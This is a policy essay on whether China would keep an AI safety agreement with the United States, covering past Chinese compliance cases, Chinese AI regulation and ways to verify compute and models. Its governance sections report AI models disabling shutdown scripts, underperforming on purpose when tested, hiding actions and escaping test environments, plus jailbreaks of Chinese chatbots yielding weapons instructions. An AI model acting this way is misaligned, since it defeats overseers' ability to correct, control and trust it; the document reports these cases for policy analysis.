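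The promise is also unlikely to explain all of the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking that May. Xi was also fighting corruption in the armed forces, where some hackers had been selling their services privately, and he reorganised the military's cyber units at the end of 2015. Shortly before the summit, American officials made it known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets, and within days Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate.

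The improvement did not last, according to American officials. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. A month later US prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Their group had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave it a way into those systems. The US government said this violated the 2015 promise. The Chinese government denied it and accused the United States of fabricating the facts.

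By then the two countries were in a trade war. The Trump administration had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods earlier in 2018, partly because of intellectual property theft, so Beijing had less to gain from complying and less to lose from another dispute. China may also have believed it was keeping to the wording of its commitment. If hackers steal the design of an aircraft engine, a government can claim it wanted the design for its air force, even if a state-owned manufacturer later uses it.

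The agreement, helped by the threat of sanctions, probably reduced hacking for a time. In this case, more clearly than in the others, China's conduct seems to have worsened as relations did.

### The banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010, and China reported that it had closed its CFC-11 factories before the deadline. The treaty's fund had agreed to pay about $150 million towards ending China's production of CFCs.

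In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, when they should have been falling, but they could tell only that the source was probably in eastern Asia. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They combined models of how the wind had carried the gas with air measurements from stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island, which did not need China's permission to operate.

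Sunyoung Park and colleagues followed the region's emissions until 2019, with the following results.

| Period | Emissions from eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7,200, give or take 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 | About 15,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000, give or take 1,000 |

The middle figure follows from the reported fall of about 10,000 tonnes, give or take 3,000. Some emissions were expected even without new production, because old foam slowly leaks the gas. Park and colleagues also found unexpected emissions of two related chemicals, which rose after 2013 and fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. This points to secret production that stopped in 2017 or 2018.

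The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, found small foam companies that openly admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal substitutes. There is no evidence that the Chinese government ordered or wanted this. It inspected foam factories and prosecuted offenders, but the illegal stocks it reported finding were far too small to account for thousands of tonnes of emissions.

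This case fits Chayes and Chayes's account of compliance, because the breach came from a government's failure to control its companies and ended after outsiders exposed it, without sanctions. However, scientists took about five years from the start of the rise in emissions to announce it, and another year to identify the region. Beijing also had little reason to resist ending the illegal production, because it gained almost nothing from it.

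### The Phase One purchases

In January 2020 China signed the Phase One trade agreement with the first Trump administration, promising to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over the next two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. Anyone could use published trade statistics to check whether China kept this promise.

Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated in 2022 that China had bought about $289 billion, or 57 percent, of the $502 billion in US exports required by the 2020 Phase One trade deal. This was less than it would have bought if purchases had stayed at their 2017 level, so China bought "none of the extra $200 billion" it had promised above that level.

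The shortfall has several explanations. The pandemic began within weeks of the signing and stopped most travel, so Chinese tourists and students could not spend as planned. Boeing's best-selling aircraft was grounded. The targets were also very ambitious, and Beijing could not order private companies and families to buy whatever the deal required. China did best in agriculture, where state companies do much of the importing, and reached about 83 percent of the target. In energy it reached only 37 percent. Since it fell short in both, the pandemic and weak control cannot easily explain the whole shortfall.

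The agreement allowed the United States to respond with tariffs. President Biden, who took office halfway through the two years, kept the existing tariffs but added none for the missed purchases. In October 2025 the second Trump administration opened an investigation into whether China had carried out the agreement. China said it had honoured its obligations and that Washington had undermined the deal with export controls and other restrictions.

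The Phase One trade deal shows that a precise commitment can go unmet even when both governments can see the shortfall. Keeping the promise was expensive for China, and it faced no clear penalty for missing it.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Is the promise precise? | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Cost of keeping it | Penalty for a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Mostly, except for the smallest explosions | Yes for large tests, often not for small hidden ones | Considerable for a growing arsenal | Damage to reputation, and possibly new American tests | No known large tests, one small one alleged |
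| Biological weapons | No, because it depends on purpose | Rarely | Low unless China wants such weapons | None automatic | Unresolved |
| Commercial hacking | No, because it depends on intent | Partly | High | Indictments and threatened sanctions | Large fall, then a relapse according to Washington |
| CFC-11 | Yes | Yes, from outside China | Low for the state | Mainly embarrassment | Companies broke the ban, and emissions later fell |
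| Phase One purchases | Yes | Yes | High | Tariffs, which Washington did not add | Missed by a wide margin |

Exposing violations was enough to get China to comply when the promise required little sacrifice, as with CFC-11, but not when it required more. Hacking fell while China faced a serious threat of sanctions, and purchases fell short of what it had promised when no new penalty followed. This pattern fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues better than that of Chayes and Chayes, although the pollution case shows that some breaches come from weak control rather than bad faith. The missile promises also fit the pattern, since China kept them best where its companies had satellite launch business to lose.

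The pattern is based on five cases, and only three have a reasonably clear result. Nobody outside a few governments knows whether China broke its promises on biological weapons or small nuclear tests. Each of the three clearer results has another possible explanation, such as the military reorganisation for hacking or the pandemic for trade. How the record looks also depends on which cases are included. Adding China's treaties on postal services or civil aviation would make it look better, and adding its territorial disputes would probably make it look worse.

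McGuire's description of the record as poor is therefore too simple. China appears to keep promises that demand little of it and to decide whether to keep more demanding ones based on the consequences, much as Downs and his colleagues would expect of any state. This is hardly reassuring, since a robust AI commitment would be demanding.

How well these cases apply to AI depends on what China promises. A limit on the capabilities of its frontier models would resemble the ban on small nuclear tests, because a breach would be hidden, would bring a military advantage and might look like permitted work. The US government could then be in the same position as in February 2026, when it had a suspicious signal, evidence it did not want to publish and a denial that nobody could disprove.

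A rule against releasing models that could help terrorists would be closer to the CFC-11 ban. Companies would be the most likely violators, and outsiders could download and test an open model, much as the Korean and Japanese stations sampled the air. But closing the factories stopped the emissions, while withdrawing a model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

A promise not to distil American models would most resemble the hacking agreement. Companies would do the distilling, the state could deny knowing about it, and the two governments would argue about which uses of a rival's model were legitimate. A rule based on intent would probably lead to a repeat of the 2018 dispute.

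### Arms control as "struggle"

China has never accepted a limit on the number of its most powerful weapons. A cap on frontier models would be that kind of commitment, so none of the five promises is a direct precedent for it.

Chinese military writers often refer to arms control as *junkong douzheng*, or "arms control struggle". McGuire takes this as a sign of deep distrust, and a good deal of the history supports him. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the 1963 test ban, Beijing called it "a big fraud" meant to preserve their monopoly. It said similar things about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows only five countries, including China, to keep nuclear weapons.

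*Douzheng* ("struggle") is a common word in Communist Party writing. Officials use it for campaigns against corruption and poverty as well as for contests with foreign powers, and a diplomatic struggle can end in an agreement. China never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1980 and promised in 1986 not to resume. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The language of struggle shows that Chinese strategists expect powerful states to write rules in their own favour, but not that China will break the rules it accepts. That expectation would give a cautious government a reason to examine the terms closely before signing.

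Chinese officials say that the United States and Russia, which have far larger nuclear arsenals, must reduce them before China joins any talks on limiting numbers. Beijing has insisted on this since 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), though it has been more open to talks with Washington about reducing nuclear risks. The two governments held such talks in November 2023, but China suspended them the following July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

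In April 2026 China's top disarmament official, Sun Xiaobo, said that China had "no interest" in the wider talks Washington was proposing, which he saw as an attempt "to shift the responsibility for nuclear disarmament to other countries" (Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026)). But by October the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

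China's objection to negotiating while its arsenal is much smaller has some merit. China has about 600 warheads and the United States has roughly 3,700, so freezing both arsenals would make China's inferiority permanent. But the objection is also convenient for China because it is still building. It had around 200 warheads in 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. If inequality is the real reason, China should become more willing to negotiate as the gap closes. If it still refuses near parity, the objection was probably an excuse.

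China has meanwhile promoted a commitment that would restrict it much less. It says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and in July 2024 it proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers make the same commitment to one another. A country with a smaller arsenal gives up little by making this promise, while the United States would lose a threat it uses to protect its allies. No inspector could verify the promise, because it concerns a decision that leaders would make in a crisis.

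Beijing could take the same approach to AI. It would then support declarations about human control, ask the country with the strongest models to accept limits first, and put off any cap on its own models until it had caught up.

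## Whether Beijing takes AI risks seriously and can make its firms comply

China already regulates AI at home without any agreement with the United States. A government that feared AI's risks would have its own reason to keep a safety commitment. Companies build most of China's frontier models, so Beijing could keep a limit on those models only if the companies obeyed.

Even if Beijing takes AI risks seriously, it may not act on them. If it does order its firms to reduce those risks, they may not comply.

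### What Chinese officials say about losing control of AI

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that "we must constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". At Davos in January 2025, the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

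These statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people, so it has a reason to look for signs that China would join in. Four of the list's thirteen entries give the views of individual Chinese scholars, and three of those feature Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The official statements mostly call for global rules or better safeguards, and none includes an offer to limit a Chinese model.

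Beijing gives up little by making such statements, which make it look responsible while Washington dismisses global governance. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* argues that scientists' dismay at the Trump administration does not make China's rhetoric more sincere.

Statements by officials and state bodies to a Chinese audience are better evidence, and they are mixed. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Party officials have been reading up on international theories of catastrophic AI risk. However, CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

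In a September article, Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, listed six AI-related risks. He put the threat to "political security", meaning the Communist Party's hold on power, at the top, according to a Newsweek report carried by the Bulgarian news site Vesti. The others included foreign spying, attacks on infrastructure and restrictions on technology exports. None was clearly about AI escaping its developers' control.

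Chinese leaders had put AI safety on the agenda by early 2026 but "haven't made up their mind" about it, according to a conversation in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes the risk seriously. In Trivium's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she argues that Beijing will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

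Her reading explains why the foreign ministry could dismiss American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering and, a day later, urge governments to strengthen safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). A government that thinks this way would support testing and emergency plans much more readily than a cap on its models.

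### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official account of AI risks is a framework from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

TC260's warnings have become more specific. In 2024 it wrote that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later it added that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing so, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

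TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour that companies have already reported. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 also wrote that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can predict and control.

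The breakout resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. So Chinese guidance covered this kind of failure within two months of the incident.

TC260 included risks from open models, which is awkward for China because its companies rely on them. It noted that people can remove these models' safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. A committee that only wanted to impress foreigners could have left this out. But TC260 also called promoting innovation the "first priority" and listed other countries' export controls as an AI safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

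The framework is guidance, so companies break no law by ignoring it, but they have some reason to follow it. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that many of China's leading experts had worked on the previous version, along with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Carnegie thought that version might serve as a foundation for later policy.

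### Research into extreme risks

Chinese work on AI risk includes testing models, which takes more effort than giving speeches. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a method for managing extreme risks and used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. They ran some of the tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) extended this work to agents that expand their own memory and tools, and to whether models would copy themselves in escape scenarios. It also proposed ways to reduce the risks. A country worried about AI risks would want this kind of research, but a bad result does not oblige any company to delay a release.

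Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding six months. Eleven research groups produced a substantial share of them. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that the research has kept growing, but that independent safety organisations have "basically no money". Chinese law puts charities under the Communist Party's leadership, and few donors support this work, so the state largely decides which safety research survives. China also has few outside groups that could press a company or a ministry to do more.

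### Which rules bind companies

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Many of these services must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Regulators may also inspect the training data, algorithms and data labeling.

Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that these rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company while it develops a model. American law does not either. Amodei has proposed such a role, with access to the training process similar to an employee's.

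A Chinese company might finish training a model in January, use it for its own research until June, and launch it as a chatbot in July. The regulator may first examine the model shortly before the launch. By then the model could have spent months writing code on the company's computers, where it would have had its best opportunity to deceive testers or escape. Inspectors could examine the training data afterwards, but that would be too late to prevent an accident during those months.

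Companies may also avoid the filing rules by publishing a model for download without offering a service. Zhao says this may not clearly count as serving the public.

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | AI services for the public in mainland China | Models that companies use only internally, and possibly models released only for download |
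| Cybersecurity incident reporting rules (2025) | Yes | Reports of serious incidents to the authorities | Any duty to tell the public |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | It sets duties, but a mandatory standard is still in draft | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents | A level of capability at which work must stop |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No | Nearly every AI risk, including deception and self-improvement | Penalties |

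The agent policy is the most relevant to loss of control. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, three agencies issued the policy, which calls on developers to improve their ability to intervene when an agent misbehaves. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia, said the mandatory standard China is drafting would be the world's first of its kind.

Beijing has generally been slow to turn its warnings into law. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new legal duties for it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the internet regulator has preferred to keep its influence through TC260's annual updates.

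### Safety as control of political content

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in AI regulation it often refers to what a chatbot might say about politics. In 2024, TC260 issued a technical standard for companies preparing to file. It lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image, though this group also covers terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. None is specifically about helping someone build a biological weapon or about a model escaping control.

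China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that some of Beijing's ideas about AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre does well on a test based on those ideas, even if it can help a hacker.

Lingua Sinica's researchers took about five minutes to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make anthrax and explosives. They used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. They contrasted this with unnamed models whose safeguards Britain's institute had taken up to seven hours to break. The two groups ran different tests, so the times are not strictly comparable, but the result shows that a Chinese regulator's approval is poor evidence that a model is protected against misuse.

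The filing system shows that Beijing can make AI companies test their products and fix them before launch. Beijing could fairly easily add questions about weapons to the same process. Tests for loss of control would be harder to add, because a question-and-answer exam on a finished chatbot reveals little about what an agent did on a company's servers during training.

CAICT, a state body, has widened its safety tests to include frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating two as high-risk and nine as medium-risk. CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, so customers could not use them to avoid the worst models.

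### What companies have promised and published

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance within CAICT. The text closely follows the commitments AI companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. Companies repeated the Chinese commitments in slightly expanded form in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not take part, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

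AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The best available evidence of compliance with the 17-firm commitments is what companies have published about their tests. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released from 2021 to mid-September 2026, and found that the developers had published safety tests for just 3.6% of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

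| Finding | Number of models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available by the day of launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

These figures probably make the companies look worse than they are. Many of the models came out before the December 2024 commitments, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figures for American companies. More seriously, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities in all three areas: cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

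Some companies outside China also do badly on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. Its two highest-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are American, so the best American companies appear to be well ahead of Chinese ones, though the worst are not.

There are some recent signs of change. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported the staged release of the new model GLM-5.3, curbs on cyber offence for Moonshot's Kimi, and a new safety department at ByteDance. The companies gave something up to take these steps, but each could reverse its decision without breaking a rule.

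### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's top prize. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

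The association's main job is to represent China abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that it was set up to test frontier models independently at home. It is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among rival bodies. AI Frontiers reported later that year that the association had no dedicated staff or budget.

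An American official could therefore discuss testing with the association's experts and get useful answers. But the association could not promise that DeepSeek would run a test, and it had no inspectors to send if DeepSeek refused.

### Beijing's power and its limits

When China's leaders care enough, they can overrule technology companies quickly. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2026 China ordered Meta and Manus, which develops AI agents, to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

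Routine enforcement is harder because other parts of the state want AI companies to grow. Local officials' promotions have long depended on economic growth, and *China's AI Landscape* describes local governments offering financial support to compete for AI companies. A city that has paid for a data centre would lose money and prestige if the centre stood idle. The central government also wants to spread AI throughout society by 2035.

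*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and a national champion. Part-ownership gives the state more influence over the company but also gives officials a reason to protect it.

Several agencies share responsibility for AI. The leaders of TC260's working group on AI safety come from the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre, a police research institute and a security testing centre. The group can combine expertise that no single ministry has. But it only writes standards, so it could not settle a dispute if the industry ministry wanted a model released and the police wanted it stopped.

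Regulators also give way to companies on practical matters. When China issued rules on AI companions in 2026, it banned virtual partners for minors but dropped draft requirements that would have been hard to apply at scale, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Dropping them may have been sensible, but it also suggests that companies could weaken a burdensome rule on frontier models before it took effect.

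Beijing's ban on bitcoin mining went against local interests, and it seems to have been only partly obeyed. Mining, like AI training, uses large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and several provinces had welcomed it. The central government cracked down in May and June 2021. University of Cambridge researchers estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from about 44 percent in May to zero in July, then rose to about 22 percent by September. They thought that many miners had carried on in secret and disguised their location.

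### Could Beijing stop a training run?

Suppose China had agreed to stop training any model that passed a certain level of hacking ability, and a Chinese company's model passed that level halfway through training. Beijing would first have to find out. Under the current rules, probably only the company would know, and if it reported the result, it could lose a model it had spent heavily on.

If central leaders learned of a frontier training run and wanted it stopped, they could almost certainly stop it. They would not need a rule about capability, since the company's executives could not expect to defy a direct order and stay in business. A run would also be harder to hide than bitcoin machines, which can operate separately in small sheds, because it needs thousands of chips working closely together. Only a few Chinese companies can afford such a run, so policing them would be easier than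 policing the many small foam factories that used CFC-11.

The outcome is much less certain if ordinary regulators make the decision. They would have to judge a technical result that the company disputed, while its local government and perhaps another ministry took the company's side. No Chinese rule specifies the level of capability at which they must act. Beijing could fix this by writing a threshold into binding law and naming one agency to apply it, and a foreign government could reasonably ask for both before trusting a Chinese promise.

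China's leaders may also be unwilling to enforce AI commitments. They stopped bitcoin mining because they saw little use in it, but they want AI for growth and military strength. If the army or a state laboratory were developing the AI, the leaders would have to halt their own project.

### Would outsiders know?

A company that had stopped training a model might look just like one that was late with a release. AI training leaves no public record like the one Bitcoin miners create by working on a shared network, so foreign governments would need other technical means of monitoring it.

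Chinese companies would have little reason to explain themselves to the public. The 2025 reporting rules require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville points out that American companies have no general federal duty of public disclosure either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several security incidents involving their agents.

Colville searched Chinese companies' technical papers for similar admissions. He found agents that had exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that had crashed internal systems. None of the papers reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside party. Either no such incident has happened or nobody has admitted to one. British testers have shown that a breakout is possible. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the controls of their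 test environment.

The state can also stop a company from publishing information it wants to share. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

Schaefer expects Beijing to respond to a major AI accident as it did to the outbreak of COVID-19, by closing itself off rather than sharing what happened. If she is right, Beijing might stop a dangerous training run without telling anyone. The United States could then mistake compliance for a concealed breach, and would find it no easier to recognise a false claim that a run had stopped.

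## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

McGuire wrote that an AI agreement would be impossible to verify, but that depends on its terms. Inspectors could use existing technology to count the chips in any data centre they were allowed to enter. But nobody can yet examine a model and reliably predict how it will behave in a war.

### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

Inspectors could not check a promise by two governments not to carry out dangerous training, because they would have no agreed way to tell which training is dangerous.

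Nuclear inspectors often had something physical to measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). An AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does, give off no such signal.

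Negotiators therefore need to measure something that tends to accompany danger. The usual choice is compute, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The agreement could then bar companies from starting a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP without declaring it in advance, and from releasing the resulting model before it has passed agreed tests.

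The two governments would still have to settle which chips count, whether several stages of training make up one run, and what score fails a test. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives a simpler rule as an example. China and the United States would declare in advance any run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers, and an undeclared run of that size would be a breach. This would let both countries keep building stronger models without surprising each other.

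MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much stricter proposal. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out training another model on that scale. The agreement would also ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. If each H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

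A rule can be easy to check but fail to prevent harm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if inspectors could prove that a model was trained with less than a given amount of compute, someone would still have to show that models below that amount were safe. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* says that checking only totals, such as a model's training compute, would probably not be enough against a government working in secret.

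Inspectors would learn more from checking more specific claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives two examples: that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo builds tools for checking such claims, so it has a commercial interest in this kind of verification. It says it needs governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim.

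### Oversight by people

In November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They name three complementary approaches the United States and China might use to check each other's AI commitments: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

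A government might hand over a list of its AI data centres and the chips in each. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start doing this immediately if they granted access.

Inspectors visiting a site would learn how many chips it has and whether the list was accurate, but not what the chips were computing, so the developer's models, data and code would stay secret. They would still see the site's size, layout and some of its security, which a military laboratory might not want to reveal.

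Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that a chip count cannot, such as a project's purpose. They also put more secrets at risk, because an engineer who knows about a breach probably also knows a lot about the model. Baker and colleagues therefore propose programmes in which staff could report only certain breaches, and only in private.

Companies' own reports are a useful starting point because they give inspectors claims to check. But the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. If a company says it ran a test and nobody else can see the model, a foreign government cannot verify that claim.

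### Proofs about a computation

Cryptography offers a way for a developer to show that it has kept a rule without handing over its model, which it may be unwilling to do. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, one party can run an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result.

Anthropic published a prototype called FlashProve in early November 2026 for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights. It later attaches a proof to a reply, and anyone with the fingerprint can check that the reply came from the same weights, which stay secret.

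Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters (weights). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), computing the fingerprint took about 39 minutes, and the provider has to do it only once per model. Checking a proof took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing a proof took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

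No company would pay 72 times the normal cost to prove every reply, but one might pay to prove a random sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 percent to the cost of running the model.

Another limit is that the prototype works on a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while AI services normally use decimals, which round differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team checked 192 normally generated replies against the whole-number version, and none matched that version's top choice of word at every point. A provider would therefore have to change how it ran its model before it could use exact proofs. Anthropic also does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code all match.

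According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic says such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They would be most useful for rules on release. If testers approved a model in March, a proof in June could show that customers were still getting that model. *AViD Workshop 2026* says it is feasible with current methods to prove which version is running. But a proof about a reply doesn't show how the provider trained the model or what the provider is doing on its other computers.

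The main idea for checking a training run is to repeat part of it. The developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, reruns the training from the snapshot at the start of each one, and checks that the same code and data lead to the snapshot at the end. If the developer saved 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeated 20, the check would take about 2 percent of the original compute.

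The verifier would learn whether the record was accurate, and perhaps whether the training data included something forbidden. The developer's secrets would stay safe only if the computers that repeated the work could not leak them. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that both countries trust, which they say would be difficult to achieve. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the building, the chips or the software.

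*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proof-of-training methods as still needing research and development. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that Amodo is working on re-running.

### Monitoring equipment in data centres

Infrastructure-based checks get their evidence from equipment in or near the chips. Some chips already have security features that protect data during processing. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software that uses these features to report whether a chip is running a particular model or training a new one. Free Times reports that outsiders would receive only a yes or no answer.

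Inspectors could also learn a chip's general location without visiting it. Servers in known places would send the chip messages, and the time it took to reply would limit how far away it could be. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds could be no more than 1,000 kilometres away by cable, since the signal has to travel both ways. Scher and Thiergart say this method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

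Other designs monitor AI chips from outside, without modifying them. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips. The LessWrong post *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the equipment first make a record of this traffic that the operator could not alter later. Inspectors would then choose parts of the record at random, and computers with no outside connection would check those parts. The inspectors would learn whether the traffic matched the declared work but would not see the model or its data.

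*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for the first step, but only as a schematic design. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a similar combination of simple monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group.

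Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip exchanged data with. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

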